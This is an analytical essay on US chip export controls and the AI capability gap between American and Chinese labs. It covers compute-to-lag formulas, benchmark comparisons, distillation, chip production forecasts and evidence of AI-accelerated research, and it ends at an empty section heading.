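By the counts given earlier, American firms have 5 to 13 times as much AI compute as Chinese firms, yet their best models are only months ahead. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI, beat every American model on a popular test of web design. Even a 13-fold compute advantage does not imply a lead of many years, and benchmark scores miss some of the areas where the shortage hurts Chinese firms most. Critics of the controls nevertheless take the small lead and results like Kimi K3's as evidence that compute matters less than US officials think.

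### Turning a compute ratio into months

AI labs train each generation of models on more hardware and with better algorithms. Effective compute combines the two, so a lab that doubles its hardware and halves the computation it needs has four times as much. With effective compute in place of hardware alone, the earlier rule for turning a ratio into a lag becomes

lag in years = log(compute ratio) ÷ log(yearly growth factor of effective compute)

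Epoch AI's database of models allows a rough estimate of yearly growth in training computation and algorithmic efficiency. OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in March 2023, with about 2.1 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with perhaps 5 × 10²⁶, so the largest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Two years after GPT-4, the March 2025 version of DeepSeek V3 scored higher with about a sixth of the computation, which implies that algorithmic efficiency grew at least 2.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives combined growth of roughly tenfold a year.

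The hardware half of this estimate is uncertain. GPT-5 seems to have used only about three times as much compute as GPT-4, and if hardware growth is measured by that increase, effective compute grew only fourfold a year. The estimate could also be too low, because the 2.5-fold yearly gain from algorithms is a minimum. A fourfold gain from algorithms, with the original hardware figure, would bring total growth to about 15-fold a year.

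| Yearly growth in effective compute | Lag at a 5× ratio | Lag at a 7× ratio | Lag at a 13× ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 14 months | 17 months | 22 months |
| 10× | 8 months | 10 months | 13 months |
| 15× | 7 months | 9 months | 11 months |

(The 7× ratio compares the 72% and 10% of AI compute since 2022 that ended up in the United States and China.)

The formula also shows why large changes in chip supply have little effect on the lag. At tenfold annual growth, doubling China's compute would shorten the lag by 3.6 months. The 600,000 H200s held up in Hong Kong would have added about a fifth to the 3 million H100e that Chinese firms could use at the end of 2025, shortening the lag by about one month. Losing all the chips they rented abroad would lengthen it by about two months.

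These figures assume that Chinese labs know every technique their American rivals use. If techniques took as long to reach China as models do, Chinese labs would be equally late in hardware and in algorithms. The lag would then depend only on how fast hardware grows, and a 7× compute ratio would mean a lag of about 17 months instead of 10. So the free flow of ideas may help Chinese labs more than another doubling of their chips would.

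The formula also compares whole countries, although a single company trains each model on a small part of its country's chips, and it ignores data, staff and distillation. Most measured lags fall between four and eight months, which at tenfold annual growth corresponds to an effective compute gap of only 2 to 5 times. Either Chinese labs make up part of the difference by other means, or the tests overstate their models' capability.

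### CAISI's eight months

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of the Commerce Department, as BIS is, tests models for the US government. In April 2026 it tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the strongest Chinese model it had seen by then. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, roughly level with GPT-5.

CAISI used a method from educational testing that treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability and each task a difficulty, and

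chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(ability − difficulty))

CAISI fitted these numbers to the results and gave equal weight to five subjects. It then compared V4 with a trend line through the best American models. On its scale, V4 scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. This 460-point gap multiplies the odds of solving a task by about 14, so GPT-5.5 should solve 93% of the tasks that V4 has a 50% chance of solving.

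| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 32% | 46% | 71% |
| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench) | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 46% | 63% | 79% |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| Olympiad and research-level science (FrontierScience) | 74% | 72% | 79% |
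| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| Three mathematics tests | 96 to 97% | 92 to 95% | 96 to 100% |

Nearly all of the gap comes from the top three rows. On the other six tests, V4 is within seven points of GPT-5.5, and it beats Anthropic's Opus 4.6 on four of them. The eight-month figure therefore depends heavily on the choice of tests, and CAISI built two of the top three itself. It had not yet published a full description of one of them, PortBench, so outsiders couldn't repeat that part. The hacking benchmark makes up a fifth of the total, and CAISI estimated V4's score on it from a subset of the tasks. CAISI also makes the crude assumption that one number describes a system's ability, which fits badly when a system is excellent at mathematics and weak at hacking.

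CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and developers couldn't train on its hidden test questions. On the benchmarks DeepSeek picked for its own report, V4 performed about as well as American models released two months earlier, and DeepSeek estimated a lag of three to six months. DeepSeek has an obvious interest in reporting a short lag, while CAISI, a Commerce Department agency, may prefer a long one, so the true lag could well fall between their estimates. But the hidden tests are better evidence of how V4 handles unfamiliar work.

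### Kimi K3 in July

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) was typical of the reaction. *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) quotes Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, who wrote that the gap had closed to "a matter of weeks". Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which had both been out for less than six weeks, ranked higher than Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely quoted average of test results.

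*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), is the most careful attempt to convert those rankings into months. It puts the lag at about a month and a half on the Artificial Analysis index and between 4.4 and 5.3 months on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which works much like CAISI's scale and accounts for the difficulty of each test. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to agent work and short coding problems, which are Kimi K3's strengths. The Epoch figure was preliminary because the analyst had to calculate it from the few results available in the first days.

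Both figures measure how long ago an American model performed as well as Kimi K3 does now. scaling01 estimated how long Chinese labs will need to match today's best American model, using Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, as the target. If Chinese models continue on their trend, they would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement, with a range of 9 to 14 months. Using only Moonshot's or Z.ai's faster trend gives between eight and nine months. The forward-looking lag is longer because American models had recently improved faster than before. It is arguably more relevant to a policy meant to slow a rival down, but it is a forecast.

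Kimi K3's results were unusually uneven. The Decoder reported that it scored 1,679 for building web pages, ahead of Fable 5 at 1,631. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems, Kimi K3 got about 39%, while some American models got close to 90%.

Kimi K3 was even weaker at hacking. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it on ExploitBench, in which a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the engine behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) adds that it never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the American models did so on about 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated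 company network, it reached step 17 of a 32-step attack on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

The evidence for this large gap is narrow. Kimi K3's hosting setup limited what the two institutes could run, and they turned off the American models' safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which only four released American-style closed models had done in earlier tests. A developer in either country can be weeks behind in one skill and most of a year behind in another. Hacking is closer than web design to the military uses that BIS cited in 2022.

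### Has the lag shrunk since 2022?

From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of Epoch AI's index was American, and Chinese models were an average of 7 months behind. The gap stayed between 4 and 14 months. No consistent series of measurements goes back to the first controls.

Later measurements conflict on whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Some compare open-weight models, which anyone can download, with closed ones, a fair proxy for the gap between China and the US because the best open-weight models are mostly Chinese. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) used Epoch AI's index, and AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* used hacking tasks. Others report a percentage difference in scores, including the Bloomberg Intelligence figures in ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap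 with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and Stanford University's annual AI Index, which Caixin Global summarised in April.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, open models | 3 months (October 2025) | 4 months (January to May 2026) |
| AISI's hacking tasks, open models | 6 to 10 months (most of 2025) | 4 to 7 months (mid-2026) |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | 10 to 15% (average over a year) | 6% (June 2026) |
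| Stanford AI Index | 1.7% (early 2025) | 2.7% (2026) |

The percentages are nearly useless for comparing sources. Earlier editions of the Stanford index used ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. The top models there score around 1,500, so if the 2026 edition also used these ratings, its 2.7% gap is about 40 points, and the American model wins 56% of votes. In October 2026, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the gap at a record low of around 3%. Two weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it scored 46 or 47 on the Artificial Analysis index, 11 or 12 points below the best closed models, which is a gap of about 20%.

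A lag can shrink in months while growing in capability, because the frontier doesn't advance at a constant speed. Edwards and Emberson found a lag of four months and a gap of eight points on Epoch AI's index. The frontier has gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate eight points would take seven months. For the lag to be only four, American labs must recently have been gaining around 24 points a year. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who follows AI closely, made a similar point in *On Kimi K3*. He thought the model was at least four months behind and probably six, which he called fewer months than before, but he added that "the months are denser now".

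The autumn models fit this mixed picture. EconoTimes also reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro took only 93 days to match an American model on the Progress Index. But it trails by a fifth on the Artificial Analysis index, perhaps because the newest American releases have widened the lead. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, but its larger GLM-5.5 is late.

Chinese models are probably fewer months behind American ones than they were in 2023 and early 2024, but the evidence that the gap has narrowed further since the start of 2025 is weak. The measures that show it closing fast mostly test popular skills such as web design and short coding tasks. An analysis by scaling01 found that if past trends continued, Chinese models would overtake American ones on the Artificial Analysis index in late 2027 but would never do so on Epoch AI's index.

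### What stretches a small supply of chips

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, told the World Economic Forum in early 2026 that "we didn't have the luxury to simply scale up compute" and that this constraint pushed the company toward research and efficiency, Fortune reported. Chinese labs have several ways of doing more with fewer chips. The controls widen the lead if American labs can use the same methods on more hardware, and are less effective if they can't.

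**Model design.** Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them for each token. Using all of them would take 27 times as much arithmetic. DeepSeek, which helped popularise this approach, also trained with 8-bit numbers and found a way to compress the stored context that a chip reads for each user. Z.ai says a new design lets GLM-5.4, with 750 billion parameters, match models three or four times its size (The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, 2026).

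Sparse designs save arithmetic but not memory, since any of the parameters may be needed for the next token. Stored at 4 bits each, 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes, before counting the memory needed to serve users. Holding them takes 15 of Huawei's smaller Ascend 950DTs, or 5 Nvidia B300s. China is shorter of fast memory than of anything else, so sparse designs suit its shortage less well than they first appear to. GLM-5.4, if it works as described, addresses that shortage better.

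American labs can use all of this, and largely do. It isn't clear that Chinese models are more efficient. scaling01 infers from a remark by the head of Cursor, an American coding company, that Claude Opus 4.8 has about 1.5 trillion parameters. If so, Kimi K3, which beat it on many tests, is nearly twice as large. Kimi K3 also tends to use more tokens to reach an answer.

DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai publish detailed papers and let anyone download their models, while the leading American labs now keep most of their methods secret. Chinese labs therefore learn a great deal from each other, and American companies learn from them too. Cursor used Kimi to build its coding agent Composer 2, and Thinking Machines, another American start-up, used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. Openly shared research now flows mainly from China to the United States. Chinese labs learn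 about American work mostly by hiring staff, hearing rumours and using American products.

Knowing that a method works is useful even without knowing the details. OpenAI used a lot of compute to discover that models reason better when trained to think at length. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model only four months after OpenAI demonstrated this with o1. A leader can't benefit in the same way, because nobody has shown what will work next.

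Training one finished model takes a small share of a country's chips. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2 Thinking, its best model of late 2025, with 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. About 2,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do that in two months. That is less than 0.1% of the compute Chinese firms could use at the time. By the same calculation, Grok 4 would take 240,000 H100s, or about 8% of that compute.

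A lab that puts most of its chips into one training run can come close to a rival that has more chips but spreads them over products and research. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, scored slightly above Grok 3, which xAI released a month later after using almost 90 times as much computation. This is an extreme comparison, because OpenAI's o1 was already better than both, and xAI may have used its compute inefficiently. American labs can also concentrate their chips, and their runs could be far larger. That would leave them fewer chips for serving customers and running experiments, but Chinese labs face the same tradeoff with fewer chips to begin with.

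### Distillation and the attempts to stop it

Distillation favours developers who are behind more than any other method does. A developer can train its model to copy a stronger model's answers, and can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's work during training. Both approaches let the developer avoid much of the trial and error that produced the stronger model's skills.

In September 2026 Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges with Claude to Moonshot. OpenAI said users connected with Moonshot had tried to extract the hidden reasoning that OpenAI's models produce before they answer. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports both accusations.

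How much this helped is uncertain. If an exchange averages 2,000 tokens (a guess, and long coding sessions would be far bigger), 23 million exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.3% of the nearly 15 trillion that DeepSeek V3 trained on. Distillation at this scale can't replace the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. It is most valuable in the later stages, where a modest number of good examples can teach a model to plan, use tools or write in a pleasing style. Mowshowitz similarly judged Kimi K3 to be closer to the frontier in its later training than in its first stage.

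Copying from American models may also explain the uneven results, as The Decoder has suggested. A model can easily learn to build web pages from examples. Writing a working exploit takes long searches with many failures, and American labs try to stop outsiders from getting help with it, so there is less to copy.

American labs also use distillation. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. But American labs have to build the stronger model first. A lab that copies a stronger model gets closer to it but rarely overtakes it, so distillation can keep a lag short without closing it.

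OpenAI and Anthropic have added safeguards that make their models harder to copy. A person familiar with Moonshot told Reuters that the safeguards had slowed the company's work and that it had turned to Google's and Meta's latest models instead. Another source said the safeguards had partly caused the delay to GLM-5.5. The weak point of this defence is that a copier needs only one strong model with poor protection, and open-weight models have none.

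If Chinese labs have kept up partly by distilling American models, some of the progress that critics of the controls attribute to Chinese efficiency came from the compute American labs used to train those models.

### What the benchmarks miss

A benchmark measures one copy of a finished model, not how many ideas the lab could test while developing it or how many people can use it.

Epoch AI estimates that most of the compute OpenAI spent on research in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. Researchers test many ideas in small experiments and scale up the few that work. A lab with a tenth of the chips can copy the successful ideas, but it can test far fewer of its own. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference in January 2026 that OpenAI devotes huge amounts of compute to next-generation research, while serving customers used up most of his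 team's compute. The resulting shortage of original methods would become apparent only once there was less to copy.

A model needs more chips to serve its users as it becomes more popular. Training happens once, but every answer needs compute, and agents that work for hours need much more than a chatbot does. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly over the coming year and to regain its earlier pace only in 2028.

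The shortage probably lowers revenue as well. China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI. That is close to the ratio of compute, but chips don't explain the whole difference, because Chinese companies also charge less, give many models away and sell to customers who are less used to paying for software. CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less to use than a comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. This doesn't prove that chips are plentiful, because a low price can reflect competition for customers as easily as low costs.

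Some of the American lead is also in models that haven't been released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview by 24 February 2026, 105 days before the public got Fable 5 in June. If the February version was already as good as Fable 5, then a Chinese model that trailed the best public model by five weeks in July trailed the best existing one by nearly five months. Chinese labs also hold models back, though probably for less time. scaling01 thinks more thorough safety testing at American labs could by itself add a month to the true gap.

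Unreleased models matter more for the export controls than for the consumer market, because a lab can use a model for research and other internal work long before outsiders see it.

### Longer gaps between Chinese models

Moonshot is the clearest case of a lab that depends on foreign chips. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Nvidia processors rented outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3. Since the November rule, Moonshot has been looking for computing capacity in Europe, and it plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

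Moonshot expects that losing all its overseas compute would lengthen the interval between its major models from six months to a year or more, which would delay Kimi K4 until about mid-2027. If each release brings the company to within five months of the frontier, a six-month interval lets its lag grow to 11 months before the next release, for an average of 8. With a year between releases, the lag grows to 17 months and averages 11. Other Chinese labs would release models in the meantime, so China's lag would grow by less than the three-month increase in Moonshot's average.

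The forecast comes from unnamed insiders, and a company that wants help from Beijing or patience from investors has reasons to sound worried. Z.ai has partly switched on a data center with Chinese chips, but sources there still expect the new rules to delay GLM-5.5 until early 2027 or later. The limits on distillation and on rented chips tightened within a few months of each other, so it will be hard to tell which caused any delay.

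## How the answer changes with time

A ban on chip sales takes effect almost immediately. Lenders and suppliers pulled back within weeks of the November rule on remote access. China needs years to replace the lost chips, because CXMT first has to make high-bandwidth memory in volume and SMIC has to raise its yields. The same control can therefore widen the American lead in 2027 and narrow it in 2035. Supporters and critics disagree partly about which of those years matters more.

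### How long Chinese output would take to catch up

If Chinese output grows faster than American output, the time until the two are equal is

years to parity = log(current ratio) ÷ log(Chinese growth factor ÷ US growth factor)

In Epoch AI's production model, Nvidia makes about 200 times as much compute in 2026 as Huawei can make with Chinese memory, and about 100 times as much in 2028. Nvidia's output grows about 2.1-fold a year over that period and Huawei's about 2.9-fold, so Nvidia's lead shrinks by a factor of 1.4 a year. At that rate, the two companies would make equal amounts of compute in about 2041.

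The rate can't hold until 2041, because each company would then be making more than 70,000 times as much compute as Nvidia makes now. The calculation still shows that parity is far off on the current trend, and that its date depends heavily on the forecast for 2028.

| Gap in 2028, starting from 200× in 2026 | Gap shrinks each year by a factor of | Years from 2026 to parity |
|---|---|---|
| 130× | 1.2 | 25 |
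| 100× | 1.4 | 15 |
| 50× | 2.0 | 8 |
| 25× | 2.8 | 5 |

The gap could shrink to 25× if Nvidia puts a terabyte of memory on each Rubin Ultra. But that would be a single change in chip design, and there is no reason to expect the gap to keep shrinking that fast.

The starting ratio matters less than the growth rates. In his testimony to the Senate banking committee, *AI and the American Dream*, Feith (2026) cites an estimate that the United States will produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s in 2026 and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000. Huawei's upper figure implies a gap of 43×. If the gap still shrinks by a factor of 1.4 a year, starting from 43× instead of 200× only cuts the time needed to close it from fifteen years to eleven.

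Huawei's total output is falling further behind Nvidia's. The 200× figure leaves out chips with foreign memory and chips without HBM. With those included, Nvidia makes about 26 times as much as Huawei in 2026. The gap would be around 50× in 2028 even if chips without HBM doubled Huawei's output that year. China's growth factor is then smaller than the American one, so the formula gives no parity date. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), which argues for strict controls, uses McGuire's figures to make a similar point. Huawei can't start to catch up until Chinese memory makers have replaced its shrinking stockpile of foreign memory.

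American growth could also slow. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project about Europe's future in AI, projects that growth in the world's AI capacity will fall from about 2.2-fold a year now to 1.25-fold by 2031, mainly because of bottlenecks around EUV machines. That shortage would not slow SMIC, which has no EUV machines, though SMIC has other limits. If the gap were still 100× when American growth fell to 1.25-fold a year, China would need about ten years to close it if its output doubled every year, or 25 years if its output grew 1.5-fold a year.

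But China can compete without matching US output. Its labs are already within months of the frontier with at most a fifth as much compute as the US has, and much of the compute they use is foreign.

### Two policies up to 2030

Developers care about how much compute they can use, regardless of who made the chips. *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026 by Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China closely, compares the compute installed in the United States with all the compute available to Chinese firms under two policies. Under the looser policy, Washington lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the big American cloud providers. Under the strict one, it enforces the controls on smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licences.

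| | 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese chip expansion | 2030, strong Chinese chip expansion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looser policy | 7× (10 months) | 5× (8 months) | 3× (6 months) |
| Strict policy | 12× (13 months) | 17× (15 months) | 5× (8 months) |

I calculated the figures in months, which are not Rhodium Group's, using the earlier formula for converting a compute ratio into a lag and assuming effective compute grows tenfold a year. The stakes look smaller in months than in compute ratios, since the strict policy adds only about three months to the lead in 2027.

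On these figures, strict controls give at least as large a gap through 2030 as a looser policy, even if critics are entirely right that controls backfire. If strict controls cause the strong Chinese expansion and a looser policy would have left it weak, both policies end at 5× in 2030, and the strict one gives the larger gap in the years before. If controls influence Chinese chipmaking less than that, the strict policy gives the larger gap in 2030 as well.

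Critics could reply that the comparison stops too early. In the case that favours them, the gap falls from 12× to 5× in three years under the strict policy, and from 7× to 5× under the looser one. If both trends continued, the gap would close around 2035 under the strict policy and around 2044 under the looser one. Extrapolating from two points is crude, but it shows that the backfire argument is strongest over the longer term. Strict controls could also provoke a bigger Chinese expansion than the one in Rhodium Group's strong case.

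The two 5× outcomes also differ in who controls the chips. Under the looser policy, Chinese firms would rent much of their compute from American companies, and Washington could in principle cut them off. Because China's domestic chip industry would be weak, the gap might then widen toward the 17× in the table. Supporters of sales hope for this leverage, but it depends on Beijing accepting the arrangement, and so far Beijing has blocked H200s that its own companies wanted.

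Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a muddled policy between the two, because the White House fears Chinese retaliation and its advisers keep gaining and losing influence. Such a policy could have the drawbacks of both. The threat of a cutoff would keep Beijing committed to self-reliance, while gaps in enforcement would let Chinese developers get more compute.

### Why the date of very advanced AI matters

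Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI to help build its successors. AI labs already do this when their models write code and run experiments. Rhodium Group uses "full" recursive self-improvement to mean that models build their successors without human help. This is not yet possible, but Rhodium Group considers it the central question in the debate over controls. If the first country to reach it gets a decisive lead, the gap in 2027 and 2028 matters far more than the gap in 2035, and a Chinese chip industry that matures in the 2030s would come too late. If the effects spread gradually, the long-run strength of each country's industry matters more.

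Faster research does not by itself lengthen a lead in time, though it can widen the gap in capability. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an American lab is six months ahead of a Chinese one, and that any lab doubles its speed once its models reach a certain level. In the six months between the American lab reaching that level and the Chinese lab reaching it, the American lab makes as much progress as it used to make in twelve, so the gap in capability doubles. The Chinese lab then doubles its speed too and makes the same progress in six months, so it is still six months behind.

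The lag grows only if the follower's research speeds up less than the leader's, and a shortage of chips could have that effect. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, uses a simple model of research in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Labour and compute for experiments count equally, so

research speed ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

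Under this model, a country with a ninth of its rival's chips and the same number of researchers makes algorithmic progress at a third of its rival's speed while people do the work. Once AI does the work, labour also depends on chips, so the country has a ninth of its rival's labour as well, and its speed falls to a ninth of its rival's.

This gives a precise meaning to Anthropic's claim that "compute advantage compounds into algorithmic advantage". Automation would also make China's supply of talent matter less. Futurum Group's *Escape Velocity* quotes Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang saying that half the world's AI researchers are in China. But the model assumes that each country discovers everything itself. Chinese labs have so far picked up American ideas within months, which would remove much of the difference.

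### The case for acting now

In May 2026 Anthropic argued that closing the gaps in export controls and stopping distillation might lock in an American lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. It said people might later see 2026 as the year American AI had the chance to break away.

The lower end of that range fits Rhodium Group's numbers. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, a gap of 12× to 17× means a lag of 13 to 15 months. The upper end would require American techniques to take as long to reach China as models do. Only hardware growth, about fourfold a year, would then count, and the same gap would mean a lag of 22 to 25 months. So a two-year lead would need strict chip controls and almost no flow of ideas, which nobody has achieved so far.

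Anthropic also argues that a short lead can be valuable in itself. In April 2026 it gave its Mythos Preview model to selected partners, and the makers of Firefox then fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese lab had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used the same flaws to attack American infrastructure. A few months of exclusive access would be enough for either purpose, so the argument doesn't depend on a permanent lead or on full recursive self-improvement.

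In early 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised investors with a strong model, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made the broader claim that China could take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything", as quoted in 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China’s Access to AI Chips Is 'Existentially Important'*. By autumn 2026 he had added a different reason for wanting a lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next models, and he proposed slowing that progress so that safety work could keep up. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and for talks with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

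A lead then gives American labs time to slow down. Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risks. Most measurements put Chinese models four to eight months behind, so a one-year American delay would use up the whole lead unless China slowed down as well. A shrinking lead could therefore be a sign that the policy was working as Amodei intends, with American labs using the time that the controls had given them.

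### The case for selling chips

Huang plays down recursive self-improvement as another step in the normal development of AI, according to Rhodium Group. On that view, there is no short period when protecting the US lead is especially important. Tighter controls would push China toward self-reliance sooner, and the United States would lose the chance to keep Chinese developers dependent on American compute.

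David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, similarly defended the H20 sales in 2025, arguing that a complete ban would hand Huawei the Chinese market. When Huang resigned in November 2026, Sacks called it a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies, according to Rhodium Group. Huang had returned to the job by early December, but Nanos and colleagues expect the tighter policies to stay.

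Nvidia and Anthropic both have money at stake. Nvidia would earn more from open sales, while Anthropic competes with Chinese labs and needs the same scarce chips. These interests are a reason to check their arguments against other evidence, but they don't show who is right.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) offers two explanations for Beijing's limits on chip imports, each calling for a different response. If Beijing wants to protect Huawei, selling a stronger chip such as Nvidia's B30A might take customers from Huawei and slow its growth. If Beijing is holding out for better chips, selling them would reward the tactic and reduce the American lead in compute. China's dependence on rented compute would also provide only limited leverage, because a threat to cut it off would probably work only once, judging by China's reaction to the ZTE restrictions.

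In February 2026, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, published a separate case for sales, *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen*. It starts from an article by Jake Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who had written that the right policy depends on whether AI progress speeds up toward superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at all mental tasks) or levels off for a long time. If superintelligence is close, they argued, Washington should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability".

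Brookings argued that progress had levelled off, writing that scaling "seems to have hit a wall", with modest gains on some tests and no dramatic breakthroughs. On that view, strict controls would make American firms lose the top end of the world's largest chip market for little gain. Within weeks, developments contradicted that premise. Mythos Preview came out in April, and by the autumn METR had found that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

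Brookings' second argument does not depend on a plateau. Brookings said that the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai, had built its GLM-5 model entirely with Chinese chips, and that the model could match the coding ability of American models at a much lower price. If true, this weakens the claim that Chinese labs need Nvidia. It is weaker evidence of how many such models China could train and run.

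A long wait for superintelligence would not justify loosening every control either. Feith told the Senate committee that finished chips give China compute now, while chipmaking tools let it make advanced chips later. If the 2030s matter most, the tools matter most, because China will need them to make advanced chips in quantity by then. So expecting slow progress is a better reason to sell H200s than to sell lithography machines. Someone who expects decisive AI by 2028 would put the chip and rental controls first, since new machines delivered now would produce few AI chips by then.

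### Evidence that AI is speeding up AI research

METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic between August and October 2026, where they examined results from released and unreleased models, figures on training compute and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the speedup, and they tentatively estimated that AI assistance now accounts for about 80% of it.

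The size of the speed-up is uncertain. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other labs. For comparing countries, 1.4 may be the better number because it reflects the American frontier more than it reflects one company's recent success. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which are easier to automate than most research.

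Outsiders can't check most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it so that other AI developers wouldn't see it, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states at the start. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes this as a sign that METR's full case is stronger than its public one. The redactions also show that Anthropic thinks its methods would help competitors, which supports the view that ideas are part of the lead.

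Cotra, who did not work on the METR report, calculated how much AI must be helping researchers to produce such an effect. Doubling overall progress without faster growth in compute would require algorithmic progress to be two to three times as fast. In the square-root model above, that requires four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra estimates that AI now multiplies research labour by about ten. Anthropic's staff informally report a multiple of about twelve. If the acceleration kept feeding on itself, a simple extrapolation would predict superintelligence within a year, though Cotra calls this naive.

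According to OpenAI's evidence, its coding agents are improving quickly but unevenly. In October 2026 they completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. Chinese developers need similar code when they move from Nvidia chips to Huawei's, so better agents could eventually make them less dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

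OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) said the company was making strong progress toward an automated AI researcher by March 2028, though people still chose the research priorities. It also warned that AI research has many possible bottlenecks, so overall progress would probably lag behind measures such as code written or experiments run.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its progress. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that the lab had found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of its production code, but people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The lab credited the unusually good results of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and investment. In late November, however, The News International reported an interview in which the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor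 in its recent gains. The pace may have changed over the autumn, or Kavukcuoglu may use the term more loosely. The October account still supports the importance of chips, since extra compute improved the model without help from self-improvement.

This is good evidence that AI is speeding up research in at least one leading American lab, but much weaker evidence that the speed-up will keep growing. The speed-up could lengthen or shorten the Chinese lag. If effective compute grew a hundredfold a year instead of tenfold, and Chinese labs shared fully in the faster progress, a 12× gap would mean a lag of six and a half months instead of 13, though the difference in ability would be the same. Faster progress would therefore make Anthropic's target of a 12-to-24-month lead harder to reach, unless research sped up much less in Chinese labs than in American ones.

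### Whether a lead would last

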